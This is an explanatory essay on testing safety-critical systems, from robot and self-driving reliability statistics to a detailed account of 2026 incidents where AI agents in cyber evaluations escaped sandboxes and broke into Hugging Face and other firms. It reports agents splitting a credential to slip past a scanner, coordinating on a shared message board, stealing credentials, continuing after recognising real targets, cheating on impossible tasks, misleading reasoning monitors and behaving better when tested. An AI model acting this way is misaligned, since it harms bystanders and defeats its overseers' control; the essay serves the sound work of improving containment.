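A hundred test cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. They could drive 3.9 million in two months, so test driving can provide useful evidence about injuries, which are about seventy times as common as deaths. A developer can also count near misses, which are more common still, but it then has to assume that near misses and deaths rise and fall together. That assumption would fail for a car that brakes for everything except wheelchairs, which would have few near misses before it first killed someone.

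Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish the safety of self-driving cars through test driving alone. They recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, but warn that even with these it may be impossible to establish the cars' safety before the public uses them.

Aircraft designers faced this problem earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they wrote their original paper in response to requirements that some critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure. By their formula, someone with no other knowledge would need to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to have an even chance of a billion more.

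Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record with earlier products adds little evidence that a new one is safe, though developers usually cite evidence of this kind in reply. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded all *n* times, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose five previous robots all proved safe therefore has a one in seven chance that the sixth will not be. Even that estimate holds only if the sixth is as similar to the others as they were to each other.

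Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first and leave the rare ones. In test data from one command and control system, the mean time to the next failure was about 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. The system had become 3.7 times as reliable, but total running time had grown nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

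Regulators have not settled how much testing is enough before people are exposed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A better approach is to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of Britain's nuclear industry, whose guidelines told designers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and to get any further safety they needed from separate mechanisms. The start-up could fit a bumper switch, wired straight to the brakes, that stops the robot as soon as it touches somebody. Pressing the switch 300 times without a failure, which takes an afternoon, shows that it fails less than once in a hundred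 times. If the software drives at a person less than once in 1,000 hours, the robot should hit somebody and keep going less than once in about 100,000 hours. Testing the whole robot to that standard would take 300,000 hours.

This calculation assumes that the switch and the software fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because inputs that are hard for one version are hard for another. Similarly, an icy pavement could keep both the software and the brakes from working properly at the same time.

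### When longer testing would not have helped

In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Trolls soon had it writing that Hitler was right and that feminism was a disease. Tay's "repeat after me" function made this particularly easy, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025). Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets, then took Tay offline after less than 16 hours.

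Microsoft had tested its chatbot Tay before releasing it. In an apology reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the chatbot to make talking to it "a positive experience". Microsoft also had experience with another chatbot, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people in China were using.

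Microsoft can fairly be criticized for testing Tay with the wrong people, but not for testing it too briefly. Another six months of the same user studies would probably not have prevented Tay's failure, because people who volunteer for such studies mostly want to be helpful. Microsoft would have learned more about friendly users and almost nothing about trolls. A red team told to make Tay say something vile would very likely have tried "repeat after me" within an hour. Even without a red team, Microsoft should have listed a function that publishes whatever a stranger types as a hazard.

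XiaoIce had 40 million users, but its record was weaker evidence of how a chatbot would behave in the United States than that number suggests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to use a reliability figure from one environment to work out the figure for another. Microsoft's own post describes the United States as a "radically different cultural environment", though the company was wondering whether a chatbot would be as captivating there.

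AI agents have the same problem when they work for longer than they did in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Earlier models stopped when a restriction blocked them, while the new one often kept trying. When a scanner blocked one attempt because it contained an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later. A check that examined one action at a time could have approved each step. Longer test tasks might have revealed this behavior, but more short ones would not have.

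OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place, and these caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. Building tests from real failures is a good way to make them resemble use. The replays are still a limited check, because the model may not misbehave the same way twice and they covered only failures that somebody had already noticed.

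Failure-free hours also lose their value when the developer changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that developers can only be confident it hasn't after running the software for a long time. Suppose the start-up updates the robot every Friday and collects its 3,000 hours over twenty weeks. Strictly, it has tested twenty versions of the robot for 150 hours each, so the bound for the version that goes out on the street is one failure per 50 hours rather than one per 1,000.

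Developers need not discard all earlier test results if an update only changes the colour of a warning light. An engineer who can show that a change affects one isolated part may keep most of the earlier evidence. Retraining a neural network gives no such assurance, because it can alter behaviour anywhere. A newer version can be worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in September 2026. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's internal tests caught these problems before release, but the company would have missed them if it had relied on the older model's results.

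A further difficulty is that some AI models recognise tests and behave better during them. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's guidelines for training runs require teams to track whether models do this. If a model recognises 90% of its test runs and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 runs to one in 100. If it recognises every test, even a million clean runs provide no evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

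The developer therefore needs to estimate how often the model recognises a test, and report that figure with the failure count. It can check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this will miss some cases. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat, and the same presumably applies to a suspicion that it is being watched. The developer can also compare the model's conduct in obvious tests with its conduct in tests built from real work. If the two differ greatly, the developer has reason to distrust the obvious tests, however many the model passed.

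### Outside evaluation

The people who test a prototype usually work for the company that wants to launch it. They may test it too leniently, and they probably miss the same flaws the designers missed. An outside evaluator helps with both problems if the evaluator can choose the tests.

AI developers have accepted outside oversight in principle for some time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in an early comparison of three companies' policies that all three intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI now uses independent evaluators to test its safeguards. On 23 September 2026, according to a headline on the site that carried 卜's article, OpenAI also agreed to let outside organisations assess its models during training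 and development. Early assessment matters for a prototype because it can do harm long before there is a finished product to inspect.

An outside evaluator can only find what its access allows. If it gets two weeks with last month's version, it can report only what it found in that version in that time. Sometimes outsiders cannot check even the basic measurements. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI proposed setting capability limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company published its models' scores, but they came from internal code and third parties could not verify them, so an outside evaluator could only repeat the company's figures.

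### The safety case

Once the developer has several kinds of results, somebody has to decide whether together they justify a trial. The developer can set out the argument for a trial in a safety case, as California already requires of driverless-car manufacturers. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines their use for the most advanced AI models.

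For the robot, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for 300 hours on six named streets, at walking pace, with an operator behind it. Several smaller claims support this. One is that the robot rarely drives at people, based on 3,000 hours of testing in the yard. Another is that the bumper stops it when it does, based on 300 test presses. A third is that the operator can move it within five seconds if it stops somewhere dangerous, based on trials on a real cycle path. The assumptions behind each claim, such as dry weather, also need to be stated.

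A safety case can reveal gaps in the evidence, though it does not find new faults in the robot. A reader who sees that all 300 presses took place on one sunny afternoon will know to ask for presses at other times and in other weather.

Developers of AI models could once rely on a simpler argument. AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, wrote that earlier models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, so testing their capabilities was enough. This argument has weakened. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. Once a model can do serious damage, the developer has to show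 that it will not, or that something will stop it, and both are harder to test than the model's capabilities.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for its own training runs. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The comparison may overstate aviation's rigor a little. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance for civil airliners that set no numerical targets for software errors because nobody could measure them with enough confidence.

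*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises the common objection that safety cases invite motivated reasoning, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. OpenAI's guidelines contain a partial answer. A different staff member looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company is to start pausing every affected run.

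The dissenter and the leaders with vetoes work for OpenAI, so the process relies heavily on the auditors. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. In December its leaders proposed requiring all developers to prove their safeguards adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold, but InfoCom notes that they did not say who would enforce this.

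A safety process can also begin too late. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover released models and, only in some cases, those used internally. A prototype can hurt someone before it reaches either stage, so its developer needs a safety case for the trial itself.

### Records a reviewer should ask for

Someone who reviews the testing after an injury should ask for records that the developer made before it:

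- The hazard list, with dates, including the hazards that the developer decided not to test and its reasons.
- The pass marks for each test, with proof that the developer set them before it saw the results.
- The exact version of the system in every test, and a log of each change between the last test and the trial.
- A comparison of test conditions with the field, covering things like weather, surfaces, the length of tasks and whether the users were friendly or hostile.
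- The full results, including failures, abandoned runs and near misses, with the number of hours or runs and the failure rate that they cannot rule out.
- Every fault report, with the name of the person who closed it and why. In the robot case, this is where a reviewer would find the engineer who saw the wheels lock in the yard.
- The red team's instructions, time and access, and anything it was not allowed to try.
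- For an AI model, an estimate of how often it recognised a test, and how the testers arrived at it.
- Any outside evaluator's unedited report, with its terms of payment and the version it examined.
- The safety case, the strongest objections that anybody made to it, the replies, and the names of the people who approved the trial.

The developer should store these records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. OpenAI's guidelines already require this for the logs of its agents' training runs and tests.

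## Tests meant to stay isolated that reached outside systems in 2026

A developer can keep careful records and still be wrong about whether its test is connected to the internet. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computers, although the testers had meant to keep the agents offline. Agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to do the same, but AISI had given them internet access on purpose.

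### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw and return a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, and the other was a research model that only a few of its staff used. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says that it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release it.

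OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also left out the instructions and the automatic reviewer that steer its products away from harmful actions. It wanted to measure the models' full capabilities so that it could design safeguards to match.

With those protections gone, OpenAI relied on isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and had no approved way to communicate with agents on other tasks. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an in-house package service that could reach the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

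The agents also used the service as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, some after writing that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

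Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI thinks they were trying to steal solutions, as does Hugging Face in a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. METR found that the agents could already work out the flags, and thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked because they expected it to disqualify flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

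On either account, the agents were cheating on a test. OpenAI describes such cheating as a long-standing problem in all current frontier language models. OpenAI knew that agents cheat when stuck, and these agents were built to persist and had instructions to hack, though it could hardly have predicted which company they would attack.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was probing the research network. The on-call responders advised that the run could continue. By then, agents had taken administrator control of the package service, which they kept for more than a week.

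On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and the next day responders discovered the takeover. OpenAI shut the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with the known vulnerabilities fixed, and told its manufacturer about the flaw. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, and that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

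Hindsight may well distort how outsiders judge the May warning, which was one odd observation among a great many test runs. The July restart is harder to excuse on those grounds, because OpenAI knew by 5 July, before anything had happened to Hugging Face, that its agents had taken over a service their isolation depended on. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, but the agents had just discovered a previously unknown one, so it had good reason to expect them to find another.

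Before restarting, OpenAI could have disconnected the sandboxes from the package service, as it did on 20 July, after the attack. Doing so earlier would have delayed some internal measurements. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, in which a program reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already used this kind of monitoring, but mainly on staff use of coding agents rather than on research tests.

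Outsiders have not checked the history of the warnings. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July onwards. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR is therefore a good source on what the agents did, but the account of what people at OpenAI knew in May and June comes from OpenAI itself.

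### Who noticed, and what it cost

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its monitoring. The intrusion had spread through its systems over the weekend of 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face published a *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

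OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because agents were by then attacking its own research systems. While tracing the agents, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion. This is how OpenAI found out that it was the attacker, as the software developer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and the public on 21 July.

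The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents also broke into a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored what they had taken in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

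### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 runs and finding six in which its Claude models broke into a total of three real organisations. The contractor Irregular had built the test environments. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular.

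The most serious harm came from four runs of one exercise, whose invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python code. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to access the company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

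The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest of them had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught any of them. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic did not begin looking until two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

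In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real computers for part of the exercise. Anthropic has since partly withdrawn that account, saying it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

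Anthropic had also contrasted its case with OpenAI's, because Claude went through an open connection instead of breaking out. That contrast reflects better on Claude than on the people running the tests. An unknown software flaw is hard to find in advance, but someone could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox.

### Meta, Google and the British government

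Meta's Muse Spark model gained internet access during a test run by Irregular. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by the evaluator was to blame, according to *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), from the legal-technology group EDRM. The model found a vulnerability, entered another company's systems and changed part of them, as The National CIO Review reports in *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*. OpenAI has disclosed that its models also reached the public internet during an Irregular test.

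Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular. According to an account quoted by Willison, the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports Irregular's defence that this was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". If so, fairly ordinary hacking was enough to do harm once the connection was open.

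AISI left internet access on during its test so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and it switched off the cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. For example, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a software developer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The attempts failed, and AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports no known harm. AISI says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

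AISI was therefore running a field test that involved bystanders who had not agreed to it. The test began four days after OpenAI publicly described what agents could do with reduced safeguards and a route to the internet.

| Case | Intended isolation | Actual access | Who configured it | Who detected it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No direct internet access | Agents broke out through a shared service | OpenAI | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Commands on 41 servers; credentials, private data and code taken |
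| Anthropic, January onwards | No internet access | Open connection | Irregular, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic | Anthropic, months later | Credentials and data taken; malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Meta | No internet access | Open connection | Irregular | Meta confirmed it | One company's systems entered and partly changed |
| Google, May | Closed test | Internet | Irregular ran the test | Google confirmed it | Three companies' systems entered |
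| AISI, July | None | Internet, on purpose | AISI | AISI's security team | 19 unauthorised actions; no known harm |

### What "keep it offline" requires

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules Anthropic drew up for outside testers after the incidents. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and testers must verify this from inside the sandbox before every evaluation. The check must cover indirect routes, because a sandbox that can reach a machine connected to the internet is not offline. Anthropic also wants testers to let the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

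A series of uneventful tests is a poor substitute for this check. Anthropic's first review found a break-in in about one of every 23,500 runs. If the runs were independent, someone who read 3,000 transcripts would have had an 88% chance of finding no break-in.

Credentials also need limits. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same login for the package service, and the agents used it to leave one another notes. It is safer to give each run its own login that opens only what the task requires and expires when the run ends. Anthropic's rules require the keys for using the model to stay outside the sandbox. But once an agent is online, limiting the tester's own credentials does little to protect anyone else, because the agent can find credentials that other people have exposed. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

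Somebody also has to watch the test while it runs. Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is how a break-in could go unnoticed from January to August. A program that reads the agent's reasoning helps, but the agent can mislead it. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when they were tried on it, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. The tester should also monitor network traffic. If a test is supposed to be offline, a connection to an outside address is a reason to stop it, whatever the agent has written about the connection.

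Developers also need a rule for how to respond to an alarm. In June, OpenAI's alarm worked, but people let the run continue. OpenAI's new procedure gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

The task itself can make an escape more likely. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, since stuck agents look for other ways through. It also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the agent has a reason to treat every real computer it finds as fake.

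A tester that switches safeguards off needs more protections than usual. Anthropic admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. The two layers should not share a weak point like the old package service, where one flaw could let out every agent that used it.

### The case for switching safeguards off

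OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that they can't measure a model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards on. If a classifier blocks every attack during a test, the developer doesn't learn what a criminal could do with the model after getting round the classifier, and might release a powerful model with protection that suits a weak one. Classifiers also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models refused because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company had to use an openly available model on its own machines.

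This is a good reason to remove safeguards that stop the model from attacking the practice target, but not those that stop it from attacking anyone else. If a monitor ends a run when the agent leaves the permitted systems, the tester loses only a run that was no longer measuring the intended skill. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that restoring its coding product's usual instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. Those instructions might also lower scores on the real task, but OpenAI could check by running some tasks with and without them.

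The argument is also weaker for the research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI says these evaluations help it decide what safeguards a model needs before release, but it was not going to release this one. It could reply that it needs to know how dangerous its internal models are, if only to keep them contained, but that is a reason to contain the model securely before testing it.

A more serious objection is that real attackers do not stay within a permitted scope, so a confined agent may look less capable than it is. AISI left internet access on largely for this reason. Testers can achieve some of this realism offline, for instance by stocking the sandbox with the tools an attacker would download. A test that needs the live internet is a field test, and the tester should run it as one, a few runs at a time, with somebody ready to stop them. Anthropic's rules allow internet access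 only if Anthropic and the tester decide that they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

### What the developers changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. Five days later it stopped training and using the research model. It has since been closing off outbound connections across its research network, moving risky code into more strongly isolated virtual machines, and building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every model with access to tools.

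Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them after its partners accepted new rules, which Anthropic also follows. It installed a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, which had never covered that situation.

Anthropic's newer models did better in a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, though not well enough to run without a sealed sandbox. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins.

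## Running a field trial in stages

A developer can limit the harm an undiscovered fault does in a field trial by starting very small and expanding only after checking what happened. If the delivery-robot start-up sends out twenty robots on the first day, a fault that appears only among real cyclists may injure several people before anybody has read the logs. One robot on one street would probably reveal the same fault more slowly, but it would put far fewer people at risk.

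### Planning a stage

The start-up should write a plan for each stage before it begins, starting with entry criteria, the conditions that must be met before the robot goes out. For the first stage, the criteria might require that the robot has finished its yard tests, Dana has practised with the stop button on a real cycle path, and a second engineer has checked every closed braking report. The second engineer's check might have prevented Mr Osei's broken wrist.

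The plan also caps exposure. Hours are a convenient unit, but the start-up should also limit where and when the robots run, because an hour outside a school at half past three carries more risk than an hour on an empty street at dawn. It should limit how many robots run at once too. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were on the message board in July, and a developer that runs so many together can accumulate a lot of exposure before its staff notice the first problem.

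Before the next stage begins, someone should have explained every incident in the logs, and the logs should cover the conditions the robot will meet next. Completing the planned hours without an accident is not enough. If all the testing was in dry weather, it gives little support for a stage in a wet November. Changing one thing at a time also helps. If the start-up adds new streets and removes the operator in the same week, its earlier record is little evidence of how the robot will handle either change, and if the robot then fails, the engineers won't know which change caused the failure.

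### How quickly exposure can grow

After 3,000 hours in the yard without a failure, the rule of three puts the robot's failure rate at no more than about one per 1,000 hours. Suppose that 1% of failures injure someone, and that the start-up will accept at most 0.01 expected injuries per stage, or one injury for every hundred such stages. If the robot has run for *n* hours without a failure, the next *h* hours should cause at most

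*h* × (3/*n*) × 0.01

injuries on average. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives *h* = *n*/3, so the first stage may run for 1,000 hours. If it is clean, the robot has 4,000 clean hours behind it, and the second stage may run for 1,333.

| Stage | Clean hours before it | Upper bound on the failure rate | Hours allowed | Total if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 4,000 |
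| 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,333 | 1,333 | 5,333 |
| 3 | 5,333 | 1 in 1,778 | 1,778 | 7,111 |
| 4 | 7,111 | 1 in 2,370 | 2,370 | 9,481 |
| 5 | 9,481 | 1 in 3,160 | 3,160 | 12,642 |
| 6 | 12,642 | 1 in 4,214 | 4,214 | 16,856 |
| 7 | 16,856 | 1 in 5,619 | 5,619 | 22,475 |
| 8 | 22,475 | 1 in 7,492 | 7,492 | 29,966 |

Each clean stage adds a third of all the hours so far, so the total grows by a factor of 4/3 each time and takes about eight stages to grow tenfold. The start-up would reach its originally planned 10,000 street hours early in the sixth stage. It should also cap the risk of the whole trial, because the formula does not limit the number of stages, and eight stages at 0.01 expected injuries each add up to 0.08.

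The schedule assumes that earlier hours resemble later ones. This is most doubtful at the first step, from the yard to the street. If the engineers think that only 900 of their 3,000 yard hours are relevant to a pavement with people on it, the first stage should last 300 hours. The same doubt applies whenever the surroundings change, for instance when the university term starts and the cycle path fills up.

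The 1% is also a guess, since a robot that has never failed gives no evidence about how often its failures would injure someone. If 5% of them do, the first stage shrinks to 200 hours and tenfold growth takes about 36 stages. A developer that wants to expand faster can try to lower the percentage, for instance by halving the robot's speed.

Suppose that late in the second stage the robot drives at a pedestrian, and Dana stops it in time. With one failure in 5,333 hours, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, or one failure per 1,125 hours, so the third stage may run for 1,125 hours instead of 1,778. Each clean stage after that adds about 21% to the total instead of 33%, and a tenfold increase in the total takes about twelve stages. This schedule applies only if the engineers leave the robot unchanged. They will want to fix it, and then they have to decide how many of the old hours still count.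 If they retrain the network that detects pedestrians, the safest choice is to count none of them and return the robot to the yard.

Stopping the trial at the first failure may prevent more injuries than the hour limits do. If a robot fails once per 1,000 hours and the start-up runs it for 10,000 hours without stopping for failures, it will fail about ten times and cause 0.1 injuries on average. If the start-up halts the trial at the first failure, the robot can fail only once, so the expected number of injuries is at most 0.01, however unreliable the robot is.

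This works only if somebody notices the failure at once and every robot stops. The hour limits are there for failures that nobody recognises until the staff read the logs at the end of the stage.

### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule is a condition, set before the trial, under which the developer halts it. Developers set it early because people with a launch date can nearly always explain why a particular event doesn't count. In June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and advised that the run could continue. If the company had decided beforehand to end any run that probed the research network, the responders would not have had to debate whether to continue.

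The start-up should halt the trial if the robot injures anyone, drives at a person, or leaves the operator's sight. It also has to define these events in advance. Otherwise, the operator and the project manager may disagree about whether a late stop in front of a pram was a failure or normal braking.

It is harder to set a halting rule for near misses, because even a safe robot will have some. Suppose the robot braked sharply once every 50 hours in the yard, so the start-up expects 20 sharp stops in a 1,000-hour stage. If the start-up halts the trial at the 30th stop, and stops occur at random, there is about a 2% chance of halting a robot that brakes as often as it did in the yard and about a 96% chance of halting one that brakes twice as often on the street. Halting at the 25th would catch the worse robot sooner, but it would also interrupt about one in six trials of a robot whose braking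 rate hasn't changed. It is reasonable to accept more false alarms early in the trial, when the staff know least.

Somebody outside the project team should have the power to halt the trial without asking permission. Her pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the launch date, and she should see the raw logs, because a weekly summary from the project manager will contain only what the manager thinks is important. She will sometimes be wrong, and the start-up should plan to lose a few days each time. Restarting the trial should be harder than stopping it and should require her agreement.

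### What drug trials can and can't teach

Drug developers have tested in stages for decades. In phase 1, researchers typically give a new drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 may involve several hundred patients, and phase 3 can involve thousands, usually with a comparison group. In a common design for cancer trials, doctors give three patients a dose, and if none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one of the first three has a severe reaction, three more patients get the same dose. If two or more patients at that dose react severely, the doctors go no higher.

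A staged trial needs enough time between exposures as well as a small number of participants. In London in 2006, researchers gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men about ten minutes apart, and all six ended up in intensive care. The trial was small enough, but the doses were too close together for the researchers to see how the first man reacted before they dosed the others. Developers make the same mistake if they begin the second stage of a robot trial before anybody has examined the logs from the first.

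Large drug trials also have data monitoring committees, whose doctors and statisticians come from outside the trial. They review the results while the trial is running, usually when the researchers themselves do not know which patients received the drug. The committee can recommend stopping because the drug is doing harm, because it is clearly working, or because the trial is unlikely to produce an answer. It usually only advises the sponsor, but a sponsor that ignores the advice still has to answer to an ethics committee and a regulator. The start-up may have neither, so its monitor needs the power to halt the trial herself.

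The comparison with drug trials fails in three ways. One is that the robot's risk falls largely on bystanders who have not agreed to it, whereas someone who takes an experimental drug bears most of the risk and has agreed to do so.

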